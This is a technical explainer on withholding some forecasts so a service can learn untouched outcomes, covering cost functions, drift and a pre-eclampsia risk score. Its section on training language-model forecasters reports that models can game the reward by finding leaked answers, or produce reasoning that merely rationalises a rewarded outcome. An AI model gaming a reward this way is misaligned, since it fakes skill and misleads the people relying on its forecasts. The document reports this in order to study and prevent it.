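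Suppose the risk in the service's riskiest tenth moves by one percentage point a year and the other risks stay the same. With the 50 groups from before, the formula gives these results:

| ε | Best training window | Extra squared error | Share of the 0.0007 advantage over a constant 2% that the service loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | 0.00002 | 3% |
| 1% | 20 months | 0.00008 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 43 months | 0.0004 | 55% |

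These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the average case in the window is half as old as the oldest. Accounting for this would change the constants but not the exponents.

The formula also assumes that the operators know the drift rate. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) points out that the drift error is unknown and cannot be estimated from the data when each moment provides only one sample. Even so, *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that a procedure with no knowledge of the drift can choose a window whose error is within a constant factor of the best available bound. That bound has the same structure as the formula above before squaring. It adds a noise term, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, to the largest drift within the window.

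A constant factor can still be large for a small service, and slow drift is hard to detect with few cases. At ε = 0.1%, the riskiest tenth supplies about 100 withheld cases a year, and the standard error on its event rate is 3 percentage points. A drift of one point a year would take several years to detect.

Some of the penalty comes from noise in the outcomes, which no algorithm can remove, so the penalty is smaller without that noise. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) reviews results for yes-or-no classification in which the features fully determine the right answer. In this setting, a learner can keep its error rate below a given level if the drift rate is no more than about the square of that level, divided by a measure of the model's complexity. The error rate therefore grows as the square root of the drift rate. If only a share ε of the outcomes is visible, a tenfold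 cut in ε means ten times as much drift between visible outcomes, which raises the error rate by a factor of about 3.2.

A sudden change, unlike slow drift, forces the service to start collecting cases again. If a new treatment made all the old cases useless, the service would need another 1,300 withheld cases before its 50 separate forecasts beat a constant one. Dai warned in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts to a shift. A small ε prolongs that period, and people see nearly all of the forecasts made during it.

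### How much earlier data can save

A service can start by learning from records that predate its first forecast. Those records show outcomes that no forecast influenced, unless the service replaced an earlier forecaster.

Suppose the hypothetical service has records of 1,000,000 cases from the year before its launch. A forecaster trained on them starts with an extra squared error of about 0.000001. After t years, the same drift as before adds 0.00001 × t² to this error. The service could leave this forecaster unchanged for almost three years before it became worse than one trained only on withheld cases at ε = 1%. At ε = 0.1%, that would take more than six years.

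The service can do better than either by starting with the pretrained forecaster and correcting it as withheld cases arrive. One way is to average each pretrained forecast with the rate observed in the new cases, weighting the forecast as if it were based on *n*₀ withheld cases. The best value is *n*₀ = *p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*², where *δ* is the typical gap between the pretrained forecast and the current risk. For the riskiest groups, *n*₀ is about 900 after one year, when *δ* is one percentage point, and about 100 after three years. At ε = 1%, each group gets 200 withheld cases a year, so after the first year the service should move its forecast about a fifth of the way toward the newly observed rate. By the end of the third year, the new cases should get much more weight than the old forecast, although the oldest of them will be starting to go out of date.

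Correcting fewer parameters lets the service withhold even fewer forecasts. The service could recalibrate instead of refitting 50 rates. It would multiply every forecast by the same factor, the number of events that occurred among withheld cases divided by the number it forecast. A year at ε = 0.1% yields about 20 events, so the factor is uncertain by about 22%. This adds only 0.00006 to the squared error, compared with 0.00009 for refitting all 50 rates at ε = 1%. A service that only needs to recalibrate can therefore withhold a tenth as many forecasts and still have less noise.

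Recalibration misses any change that the single factor cannot describe. If the risk in the riskiest tenth rises from 10% to 13% and the risk elsewhere stays the same, the overall event rate rises from 2% to 2.3%. Recalibration then raises every forecast by 15%, which gives the riskiest tenth 11.5%, about half the correction it needs, and makes the other forecasts slightly too high. If the risk in the riskiest tenth falls to 7% while the risk elsewhere rises to 1.44%, the overall rate stays at 2% and recalibration changes nothing.

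### Training language models on questions with known answers

With language models, developers can get far more training data from the past. A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so the model has to forecast the answer to a question about a later event, even if people already know it. Developers can score the forecast immediately and update the model, usually by reinforcement learning with the negative Brier score as the reward.

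Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* with a model of 14 billion parameters. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 questions written by a computer system. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. On 1,265 later questions, the model's average Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.199 after training on the first 10,000 questions. After training on all 110,000, and with seven forecasts combined for each question, it reached 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151. Three of the five researchers work for the company that developed the question-writing system, so independent replication would be useful.

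At ε = 1%, the hypothetical service would need 11 years to collect 110,000 withheld cases. The comparison favours past questions, even though each one is less informative about the service's own cases than a withheld case would be.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked on a similar scale in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 short-answer questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. A different small model gained 25 percentage points in accuracy from the same data, and its accuracy and Brier score kept improving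 with more training questions.

Outcomes are noisy, though, and the reward can push a model towards extreme forecasts. Turtel and colleagues found that under the standard algorithm, 39% of the model's forecasts ended up below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. The algorithm rescales the rewards for each question to have the same spread, which hides the difference between a small miss and a large one. Removing the rescaling cut the share of extreme forecasts to 8%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extremes as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping the training early. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) adds that rewarding a model for a single outcome can lead it to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

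### When the answers leak

A backtest scores a forecaster on past events as if they were still in the future. Backtesting and training are both valid only if the forecaster has no information from after the date of its forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, proves that if no information about the outcome has leaked, the model with the highest training reward is also the best forecaster. If some has leaked, a model can earn more reward by finding the leaked answer than by forecasting, and that ability is useless for real forecasts.

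Chandak and colleagues told their question-writing model not to give away the answer, but more than 40% of the questions they selected contained it word for word. Training on 30,000 questions with these leaks made their forecasting model worse than it was before training, while training on the same number with the leaks removed improved it. When they also applied all their other quality filters, 10,000 questions gave better results than the 30,000.

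Leaks can also enter in less obvious ways, because websites update articles after their publication date and a search engine's ranking may reflect what happened later. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead of a search engine, and only gave the model articles from at least a month before the answer became known. Turtel and colleagues used a search service, but had another model flag test questions whose headlines gave away later information, and dropped those questions.

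The choice of questions can also reveal the future. A question such as "Will this happen before December?" resolves early only if the answer is yes, so a set of already resolved questions will contain too many with that answer. The same bias arises when a service scores only the ten-year forecasts it can already check. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by including only questions whose original closing date had passed.

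Finally, the model's original training data may already contain the answers. Developers do not always publish a knowledge cutoff, and when Chandak and colleagues asked their Qwen3 model for its cutoff, it gave inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Their training questions concern events from January 2024 onward, so the original data may cover some of them. The test questions are safer because the events happened after Qwen3's release in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues showed each training question only once, in chronological order. A model that saw the questions again in effect learned later outcomes and overfitted badly.

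Live questions remove most of these problems. *FutureWorld* (2026) has a model forecast events that have not happened yet and rewards it when they resolve. Its developers trained a model this way for eight consecutive days, saved a copy after each day, and compared the copies on the same 500 questions. But a live system has to wait for each outcome, so it learns quickly only from questions that resolve quickly.

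### What past data cannot teach

Once people act on a forecaster's answers, the forecaster needs cases where its answer was withheld to learn from new events, even if its training on past questions was excellent.

New models make this more pressing. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value as developers adopt base models with later cutoffs, because the newer models have already read about the events. Developers then need questions about more recent events, but these are also the most likely to be contaminated, since an earlier version of the forecaster may have been in wide use by then and its forecasts would have influenced some of the answers.

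Older data also don't reflect later changes. In the electricity market that Lin and colleagues studied, a forecaster fitted only to the earlier period would have predicted about nine times too many spikes in the calmer test period, and more data from the earlier period would have narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong rate. About 1,000 independent cases from the new period would measure the new rate to within 0.4 percentage points and correct most of the error. A large shift in the overall rate takes few cases to correct because it affects every case. A change in which cases are most at risk is harder to detect because only withheld cases in the affected groups provide evidence of it, and at a small ε there may be only a few of them each year.

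## What share of forecasts should be withheld?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use a cost function to express the trade-off between leaving people unwarned and issuing inaccurate forecasts. The best size for the withheld set is the one that minimises this function.

### The cost function

If a service makes *N* forecasts in a period and withholds *n* of them, the expected total harm is

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

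Here *k*₁ is the average harm per withheld case, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average harm per shown case when the forecaster has trained on *n* withheld cases. If harm means the number of events, *k*₁ is the event rate when nobody sees a forecast. Operators usually know *N* in advance and can estimate *k*₁ from old records. Estimating *k*₂(*n*) is harder because it depends on forecasters that nobody has built yet.

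The two terms refer to different periods. The operators withhold *n* forecasts near the end of one period, train a new forecaster on those cases, and use it throughout the next. The formula assumes that they withhold *n* forecasts again in that next period, so *N* − *n* people see the new forecasts, and that each forecaster learns only from the latest withheld set.

A simple learning curve is *k*₂(*n*) = *c* + *a*/*n*, where *c* is the harm per shown case with a perfectly trained forecaster and *a* measures how much data the forecaster needs. Substituting this into the cost function gives

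ℓ(*n*) = *cN* − *a* + (*k*₁ − *c*)*n* + *aN*/*n*.

Only the last two terms depend on *n*. The first of them, (*k*₁ − *c*)*n*, is the harm that warnings would have prevented among the withheld cases. The other, *aN*/*n*, is the harm that inaccurate forecasts cause among the shown cases. The slope of the total is (*k*₁ − *c*) − *aN*/*n*², which is zero when

*n*<sub>opt</sub> = √(*aN* / (*k*₁ − *c*)).

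At this point the two kinds of harm are equal.

The formula is simpler if we let *M* = *a*/(*k*₁ − *c*), the number of training cases needed for the forecasts to be no worse than having none. Then *n*<sub>opt</sub> = √(*MN*), and the best share to withhold is √(*M*/*N*).

### The hypothetical service

For the hypothetical service, *k*₁ is 0.02 and *c* is 0.018, so *k*₁ − *c* is 0.002. Suppose *a* is 0.2. The forecasts then break even at 100 training cases, and the best withheld set is √(100 × 1,000,000), or 10,000 cases, which is 1% of the total. The table shows the extra events per year compared with a perfect forecaster that withholds nothing:

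| Withheld cases | Share | Extra events among withheld cases | Extra events from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 200 | 202 |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 2% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 200 | 2 | 202 |

Withholding twice or half the best number of cases adds only a quarter to the extra events, but being off by a factor of ten multiplies them by five. Errors in the inputs also matter less because the best number depends on their square root. If *a* were really 0.8, the best set would be 20,000 cases, and a service that withheld 10,000 would have 100 extra events, compared with 80 at the best size.

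The value of *a* depends on how much the forecaster has to learn. A constant forecast of 2% has a squared error of about 0.0007 and prevents no events, so it loses the whole benefit of 0.002 prevented events per case. If lost benefit is proportional to squared error, each unit of squared error adds about 2.8 events per case. A service that only recalibrates an existing forecaster then has an *a* of about 0.16 and should withhold about 9,000 cases. A service that estimates 50 separate rates from scratch has an *a* of about 2.6 and should withhold about 36,000 cases, or 3.6%, which still leaves about 140 extra events a year. If it withheld only 0.1%, its forecasts would do more harm than good.

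This explains why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues found that a more accurate risk score does not necessarily need a smaller withheld set. A more complex model may have a lower *c*, which increases the loss from withholding, but also a higher *a*, which makes data more valuable.

### Slower learning curves

Many forecasters improve more slowly than 1/*n*. If *k*₂(*n*) = *c* + *a*/*n*<sup>*b*</sup>, with *b* between 0 and 1, and the withheld set is a small part of the total, the best size is approximately

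*n*<sub>opt</sub> = (*abN* / (*k*₁ − *c*))<sup>1/(1+*b*)</sup>.

With *b* = 1 this is the square-root formula. With *b* = ½, the best size grows as *N*<sup>2/3</sup>, so a service with 1,000 times as many cases should withhold 100 times as many, instead of 32 times. At the optimum, the harm from withholding is *b* times the harm from inaccuracy, so withholding causes a smaller share of the total harm when the curve is slower.

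Suppose the hypothetical service still breaks even at 100 training cases but has *b* = ½, so that *a* = 0.02. It should then withhold about 29,000 cases, and it will have about 170 extra events a year, two-thirds of them from inaccuracy.

The same calculation appears in the theory of bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. In a simple strategy called explore-then-commit, the learner tries options at random for the first *n* of *T* rounds and then uses whichever looked best for the rest. The learner loses a roughly fixed amount in each exploratory round. After that, its estimates are wrong by about 1/√*n*, and in the worst case it loses about that much in every remaining round. The total loss is therefore about *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring constants. The best *n* and the resulting loss both grow as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

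A service with a 1/*n* learning curve does better than this, with a loss that grows as √*N*, because the harm from a slightly wrong forecast is proportional to the square of the error. A forecast of 10.5% instead of 10% changes few decisions, and those were close calls. In the bandit's worst case, a small error can make the learner commit permanently to the wrong option, and its loss is proportional to the error itself. A service that must choose between a few candidate forecasters is in a similar position to the bandit learner. The regret bound for label-efficient prediction also falls as 1/√*n*, so minimising the sum of that bound and the loss from withholding gives *T*<sup>2/3</sup> again.

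Better bandit strategies reduce the loss to about √*T* by continuing to learn from the options they are using. A service that learns only from withheld cases can't do this, because when it shows a forecast, which is when it is useful, it can't see what would have happened without one.

### When there is a best size

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, for any learning curve that satisfies four assumptions, the expected cost falls steadily up to a best size and rises steadily after it.

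1. The harm per withheld case does not depend on how many cases the service withholds.
2. More training data always makes the forecaster more useful.
3. A forecaster with very little training data is worse than none, and one with enough is better.
4. Each additional training case helps less than the one before.

The first assumption matters most. It fails if doctors who see many scores learn to guess the withheld ones. Patients whose scores are withheld are then better off than the formula assumes, but their outcomes no longer show what would happen without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not think this is serious if the change in doctors' behaviour lasts, because it then counts as drift. If it does not last, operators could assign some doctors only to patients whose scores are withheld and others only to patients whose scores are shown.

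The second and fourth assumptions can fail for complex models, whose errors sometimes rise with more data before falling again. The cost function may then have two low points. A best size still exists as long as some amount of data makes the forecaster better than none, but it is harder to find. In a simulation with two low points, an algorithm that assumed a smooth power-law curve settled between them, where the cost was well above the minimum, while a more flexible algorithm found both.

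If the third assumption fails because the service already has a useful forecaster before it collects any data, the best size could be zero. Withholding some forecasts is worthwhile only if the improved forecaster, used on the remaining cases, prevents more harm than the existing one would if used on every case.

### How the cost grows with population

The cost function covers one round of updating. In a second set of theorems, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare strategies over many rounds. They measure cost as the number of events beyond those that would occur if everyone acted on the true risks.

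They assume that the true risks and the mix of cases drift gradually, that the forecaster's squared error falls as 1/*n*, and that cases arrive at a steady rate. They also assume that accurate forecasts prevent events, and that inaccuracy reduces this benefit in proportion to the squared error.

If the update frequency is fixed, the best size for the withheld set is of order √*N*, where *N* is the number of cases. A service with 100 times as many cases should therefore withhold ten times as many forecasts. Its total cost still grows in proportion to *N*, because forecasts go out of date between updates and this affects every case. For large *N*, the withheld set adds a negligible share of the total cost, which approaches that of an idealised system that could learn outcomes unaffected by forecasts without withholding any.

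If the service also updates more often as it grows, its total cost can grow as slowly as *N*<sup>2/3</sup>. To see why, suppose it withholds *N*<sup>*r*</sup> cases per update and makes *N*<sup>*s*</sup> updates a year. The cost has three parts, apart from constants:

- withholding, which adds *N*<sup>*r*+*s*</sup>
- noise in the forecaster, which adds *N*<sup>1−*r*</sup>
- drift between updates, which adds *N*<sup>1−*s*</sup>.

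Setting both *r* and *s* to 1/3 makes all three equal to *N*<sup>2/3</sup>. A service 1,000 times as large would then update ten times as often, withhold ten times as many cases each time, and have 100 times the total cost. Explore-then-commit also has an exponent of 2/3, but because of slow learning rather than drift.

The exponent 2/3 is also an upper limit, and a loose one when drift is gradual. The proof allows the error from drift to grow in proportion to the time between updates, but the squared error from steady drift grows as the square of that time. With the square, the third part becomes *N*<sup>1−2*s*</sup>, and the same balancing gives *N*<sup>3/5</sup>.

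For a service of a given size, updating either too often or too rarely can increase the number of extra events. Suppose the risk in the hypothetical service's riskiest tenth drifts by one percentage point a year, and the service withholds cases just before each update. With *a* = 0.2 and one update a year, withholding and noise cause about 40 extra events a year, and drift causes about 9. The total of about 49 would rise to about 59 with two updates a year, and to about 66 with one update every two years.

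Total loss grows at least in proportion to *N* under naive updating, never updating, and any other method whose forecasts stay wrong on average no matter how much data it has. For naive updating, the proof considers pairs of consecutive periods. An inaccurate forecaster does harm in the first period, while an accurate one prevents many events, so the next forecaster, fitted to those outcomes, is inaccurate in the second. Each pair therefore adds at least a fixed loss per case.

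The comparison applies to large populations, but a small service may lose less by updating naively, at least at first. In the hypothetical service, the naive forecast for the riskiest tenth is 8% instead of 10%, which is a squared error of 0.00004 averaged over all cases. This error leads to about 110 extra events a year, compared with 40 for the best withheld set. With only 100,000 forecasts a year, the naive error would lead to about 11 extra events and the best withheld set to about 12. Repeated naive refitting can also cause swings, which this one-round calculation leaves out.

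### What the theorems need

If nothing drifts, the best strategy is to keep the original forecaster and withhold nothing, although naive updating is still costly. If the forecaster has the wrong form, so that its error levels off above zero, the cost of the withheld-set strategy also grows in proportion to *N*. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect this strategy to remain closer to the idealised rival than the alternatives do.

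Lost benefit need not be exactly proportional to squared error. If it lies between two powers of the squared error, the total lost benefit under naive updating still grows linearly. The *N*<sup>2/3</sup> result changes to *N*<sup>2/(2+*u*)</sup>, where *u* is the power in the upper limit and is at most 1. If *u* is ½, so that small errors do disproportionate harm, the total grows as *N*<sup>0.8</sup>.

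Sudden changes break the assumption of gradual drift, though a withheld set still provides new data to start again with. The formula also requires *k*₁ to be finite, so it does not apply if denying a warning to even one person is unacceptable.

### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied the cost function to the ASPRE score for pre-eclampsia. They imagine a region of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year, where statisticians refit the score every five years, so *N* is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest assessed risk.

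They estimated *k*₁ from a study of about 8,900 women, of whom 239 developed pre-eclampsia. They estimate that, without the ASPRE score, the tenth of women whom doctors would judge to be at highest risk includes about 20% of the cases. Without aspirin, the risk is 5.4% for these women and 2.4% for the others. The calculation multiplies the first group's risk by 0.37 to account for aspirin, which gives an overall risk of 2.35%.

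They could not obtain the data behind the original score, so the learning curve comes from simulated patients. In Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *ASPRE example*, a guide to their software, they simulate 58,794 pregnancies from published statistics and treat a rescaled version of the existing score as the true risk. They then estimate the rate of pre-eclampsia for scores trained on 120 different sample sizes. The fitted curve is

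*k*₂(*n*) = 0.02025 + 0.347/*n*<sup>0.889</sup>,

which is a little slower than 1/*n*. Real patients' risks would not follow the existing score so neatly, so the real curve might be slower still.

They used two algorithms to find the best size. One fits a power law like this one and chooses each new sample size to make the final answer as precise as possible. The other fits a flexible curve with its own estimate of uncertainty and tries the sizes that seem most likely to lower the cost. The first algorithm's results changed between versions of the work:

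| Version | Algorithm | Best withheld set | Range | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint and software guide | Power law | 10,271 | 8,103–12,438 | 8,172 |
| Version accepted by the *Annals of Applied Statistics* | Power law | 12,684 | 10,811–14,556 | 8,177 |
| All three | Flexible curve | 13,313 | 9,210–17,619 | 8,164 |

The ranges for the power law are 90% confidence intervals. The range for the flexible curve contains every withheld-set size with more than a 10% chance of resulting in fewer than 8,164 cases. In the accepted text, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend a withheld set of about 12,000 pregnancies, but the figure in the abstract of the published article is around 10,000.

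The disagreement hardly matters, because the number of cases changes little near the best size. On the guide's curve, a withheld set of 5,000 to 20,000 leads to at most about 17 more cases over five years than the best size, while a set of 1,000 would lead to about 230 more. There would be about 9,400 cases if nobody used the score, and about 8,100 with a perfectly trained score and nothing withheld.

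The estimate of *k*₁ is a bigger problem. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give it as both 2.35% and 2.2% in the preprint, and as both 2.35% and 2% in the accepted version. The results match 2.354%. The 2% figure can't be right, because it is lower than the 2.025% risk with a perfectly trained score, which would leave no reason to use the score. Even the 2.354% figure has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. Moving *k*₁ by one standard error in either direction would change the best size on the guide's curve from 10,271 to about 8,300 or 14,600, a wider range than the printed interval.

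The two halves of the calculation also assume different base rates. The estimate of *k*₁ comes from a study in which 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, but the simulated patients behind *k*₂(*n*) have a rate of 2.4%. This difference accounts for most of the 0.33-point gap between *k*₁ and *c*. Scaling *k*₁ to the lower base rate gives about 2.11% and reduces the gap to 0.09 points. The best number of pregnancies to withhold then rises to about 20,000, and the score prevents at most about 350 cases in five years instead of 1,300. A service that withheld the 10,271 that the formula originally recommended would have only about eight more cases than the minimum, so the error matters less for choosing how many forecasts to withhold than for estimating the score's value.

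Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest withholding these cases late in the five-year period, so that they are recent when the statisticians refit the score. Withholding 12,684 scores affects 3.2% of all pregnancies over the five years, but if the hospitals withhold them all in the last year, it affects 16% of that year's pregnancies.

### Small populations and the safer error

A forecaster needs about as much data to become accurate in a small population as in a large one, but fewer people benefit from the improvement. The best number of withheld cases therefore falls as the population shrinks, though only as its square root, so the best share rises. With the same *a*, *k*₁ and *c* as the hypothetical service, the formula gives:

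| Forecasts a year | Best withheld set | Share | Extra events a year | Share of preventable events lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 3.2% | 12 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 40 | 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 0.2% |

A service with only 400 forecasts a year would have to withhold half of them, and would prevent about one event every five years. Small services can do better by sharing data, by starting from a forecaster that someone else has trained, or by updating less often if drift is slow. Updating every five years instead of every year makes *N* five times as large and cuts the best share by more than half.

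Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise operators who are unsure of the best size to withhold too many cases rather than too few. Above the optimum, the harm rises at most linearly, but below it the harm can rise much faster. In the hypothetical service, withholding 9,000 cases too many raises the number of extra events from 40 to about 49 a year, while withholding 9,000 too few raises it to 202. The worst case is also less harmful when too many are withheld. Withholding every forecast would fail to prevent the 2,000 events that the service could have prevented, whereas training on 50 cases would lead to 4,000 extra events, which is 2,000 more than if the service did not exist.

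The advice is about the number of cases to withhold, not the proportion. With a 1/*n* learning curve, withholding twice the best number leads to as many extra events as withholding half of it. With a slower curve, withholding too many cases by a large factor is worse than withholding too few by the same factor. In the example with *b* = ½, withholding ten times the best number leads to about 610 extra events a year, while withholding a tenth of it leads to about 375.

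The cost function also leaves out the value of withheld cases for checking whether the forecaster works or whether a replacement would be better, though it counts their value for training. Raising ε from 1% to 2% would cut the time the service needs to detect a gap of 0.001 in Brier score between two forecasters from two years to one. It would also lead to about ten more events a year, with 20 more among people who get no warning and 10 fewer among people who do.

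## Can outcomes that followed shown forecasts be reweighted and used?

Operators could learn from shown forecasts instead of withholding more, but only if they assume something about how forecasts affect outcomes. At ε = 1%, the service already records outcomes for 99 shown cases for every withheld one. Importance weighting, the usual statistical method for learning about one rule of action from data gathered under another, weights each case according to how often the rule in use produces it, but it gives shown cases a weight of zero.

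### The weight of a shown case

An importance weight is a ratio of two probabilities. The top is the chance that the rule of interest would treat the case as the service did, and the bottom is the chance that the service itself would do so. The service withholds a forecast with probability ε and shows it with probability 1 − ε. To learn about untouched outcomes, the rule of interest is "show nothing", which withholds every forecast. The weights are therefore

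- withheld case: 1/ε
- shown case: 0/(1 − ε) = 0.

A shown case gets zero because it could never occur under "show nothing". Let *Y*<sub>i</sub> be the outcome of case *i*, and let *W*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the service withheld its forecast and 0 otherwise. The estimated event rate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *W*<sub>i</sub>*Y*<sub>i</sub>/ε.

This is right on average because the probability ε of being withheld cancels the division by ε, as in the weighted updates.

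At ε = 1%, each of the roughly 200 events among withheld cases counts as 100 events. That makes 20,000 events in 1,000,000 cases, or 2%, the same as the unweighted rate in the withheld set. The weights scale the withheld cases up to the whole population but don't make the estimate more precise. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² for weights *w*, is (10,000 × 100)²/(10,000 × 100²), or 10,000. Operators should divide by the number of cases they actually withheld instead of by ε*N*. The difference is negligible for a 2% event, but dividing by ε*N* would double the variance for an event that occurs in half of all cases.

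Weighting shown cases by 1/(1 − ε) would be a mistake, because it would estimate the event rate if the service showed every forecast, which is 1.8%. Counting all cases equally would give 1.802%.

### Overlap

Importance weighting requires overlap, so every kind of case must have some chance of being observed under the rule one wants to learn about. Here, every kind of case must have some chance of having its forecast withheld, and using a single withholding probability ε above zero guarantees this. Operators can also withhold some kinds of forecast more often than others and adjust the weights, as long as no withholding probability is zero.

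Suppose the service always showed its forecasts for the riskiest tenth of cases. Their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The withheld cases would come only from the other nine-tenths and have an event rate of 1.1%. In the riskiest tenth, operators would see a rate of 8%. That fits a 10% risk without warnings, but it also fits 8% if warnings did nothing, or 30% if they worked very well. More cases would make the 8% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of these is true. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026), a theoretical paper on multi-step reasoning, proves more generally that if a rule never takes some action in some situations, two different worlds can produce exactly the same data, and you can't tell them apart by collecting more data from the same rule. Solving this takes either an assumption that links the missing outcomes to the observed ones, or a rule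 that sometimes takes the missing action.

A tiny probability satisfies the condition in principle, but a few cases must then represent very many others. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) therefore requires the probability of each treatment to always stay above a fixed minimum.

### Forecasts that nobody acted on

Outcomes that followed unread warnings may not be representative, even though the warnings seem not to have affected them. People choose which warnings to read, and their reasons may also affect the outcome.

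Suppose half of the 100,000 cases in the riskiest tenth have a danger sign that staff can see but never record. The untouched risk is 15% with the sign and 5% without it, which averages 10%. Staff open the forecast in 80% of the cases with the sign and 20% of the others. The 50,000 cases with unread forecasts therefore include 10,000 with the sign and 40,000 without, and their event rate is 7%. The standard error is only 0.11 percentage points, but the estimate is further from the true 10% than the 8% that naive updating would give.

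Outcomes that followed unread forecasts can be used if something close to chance decided which forecasts went unread. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctor has chosen not to use the score. These patients can serve as a natural withheld set if their features are typical of the population and their doctor treats them as other doctors would without the score. Operators can check the features against their records, but the doctor's behaviour is harder to check. A computer failure that blocked all forecasts for a day would also produce a natural withheld set, though its roughly 2,700 cases would share anything else unusual about that day.

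Another idea is to use records of treatment. The untouched risk for patients with features *x* is

*f*(*x*) = P(event | *x*, treated) × P(treated | *x*, no score) + P(event | *x*, untreated) × P(untreated | *x*, no score).

Hospitals could ask doctors how often they would treat without a score, and estimate the risks with and without treatment from ordinary records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why this usually fails. Suppose, as in the pre-eclampsia example, that the risk is 2% with aspirin, 70% without it and 60% under usual care, where about 15% of the women get aspirin. If the score flags all of these women and they all get aspirin, the records contain no similar untreated women from whom to estimate the 70%. Without that figure, the formula allows a risk under usual care anywhere from 0.3% to about 85%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends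 methods that report such a range instead of a single number, but this range is too wide to guide treatment.

Doctors who sometimes leave flagged women untreated would fill the gap only if they did so often and at random, not because they judged those women safe. To use patients who got only standard care, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) requires that, among patients with the same forecast, the decision to treat be unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that unrecorded factors are a problem even when the hospital records every treatment. Introducing a score changes which patients doctors treat, so those left untreated differ in unrecorded ways from those who would have gone untreated without the score.

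### Learning from the published value

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, instead record the published forecast and train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and that forecast. If the second model captures how outcomes respond to forecasts, operators can use it to estimate what would happen if they published a different one. In the paper's notation, this estimate is of E[*Y* | *x*, do(*ŷ*)], the expected outcome for a case with features *x* when the published forecast is set to *ŷ*.

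Reweighting these outcomes requires that a forecast affect the outcome only through its own published value and leave the features of the cases unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls part of this requirement locality, meaning that a person's outcome does not change when only other people's forecasts change. Car navigation violates locality because one driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to everyone else. Storm or infection warnings could violate it too if neighbours protect each other.

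Even when these assumptions hold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of the forecast generally can't be recovered if the forecaster is a fixed function of the features. Every case with the same features gets the same forecast, so the data never show what a different forecast would have done. If the riskiest tenth always gets a forecast of 10% and then has an event rate of 8%, a model that ignores the forecast and predicts 8% for that group fits as well as one that attributes part of the rate to the forecast. This is the overlap problem again, but here the missing variation is in the forecast's value, not in whether it was shown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* notes that risk scores are often fixed functions of the features.

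Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions, any one of which solves the problem.

If a system adds random noise to its forecasts before publishing them, cases with the same features get different forecasts. We can then use the data to draw conclusions about any new forecaster whose forecasts for each kind of case are ones the noisy system could have published. Some systems already add such noise to protect privacy. Elsewhere it may be unacceptable. A lender, for example, would have to set interest rates partly at random.

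The effect of a shown forecast can be separated from the direct effect of *x* if the forecaster is more complex than the risk itself. Suppose the outcome equals α*x* + β*ŷ*, and the forecaster is *ŷ* = γ*x*² + ξ*x*, with γ above zero. The direct effect of *x* is a straight line, so any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecast, and the size of the curve gives β. The two effects must also add up without interacting. Requiring a more complex forecaster is strange for a warning service, because a forecaster that exactly matched the risk without a forecast would have the same shape as the direct effect, and the method would stop working.

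If the service publishes only "high risk" or "low risk", operators can compare cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. Their features are nearly the same, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff must come from the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Extending the result to cases far from the cutoff again requires the effects of the features and the label to add up without interacting.

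They tested these conditions on American census data with simulated forecast effects. When the forecaster was a fixed function and none of the three conditions held, adding the published forecast as an input made predictions under a new forecaster worse. Under each of the three conditions, adding it prevented that failure. Because the effects were simulated, the experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but provides little evidence of how often they are true.

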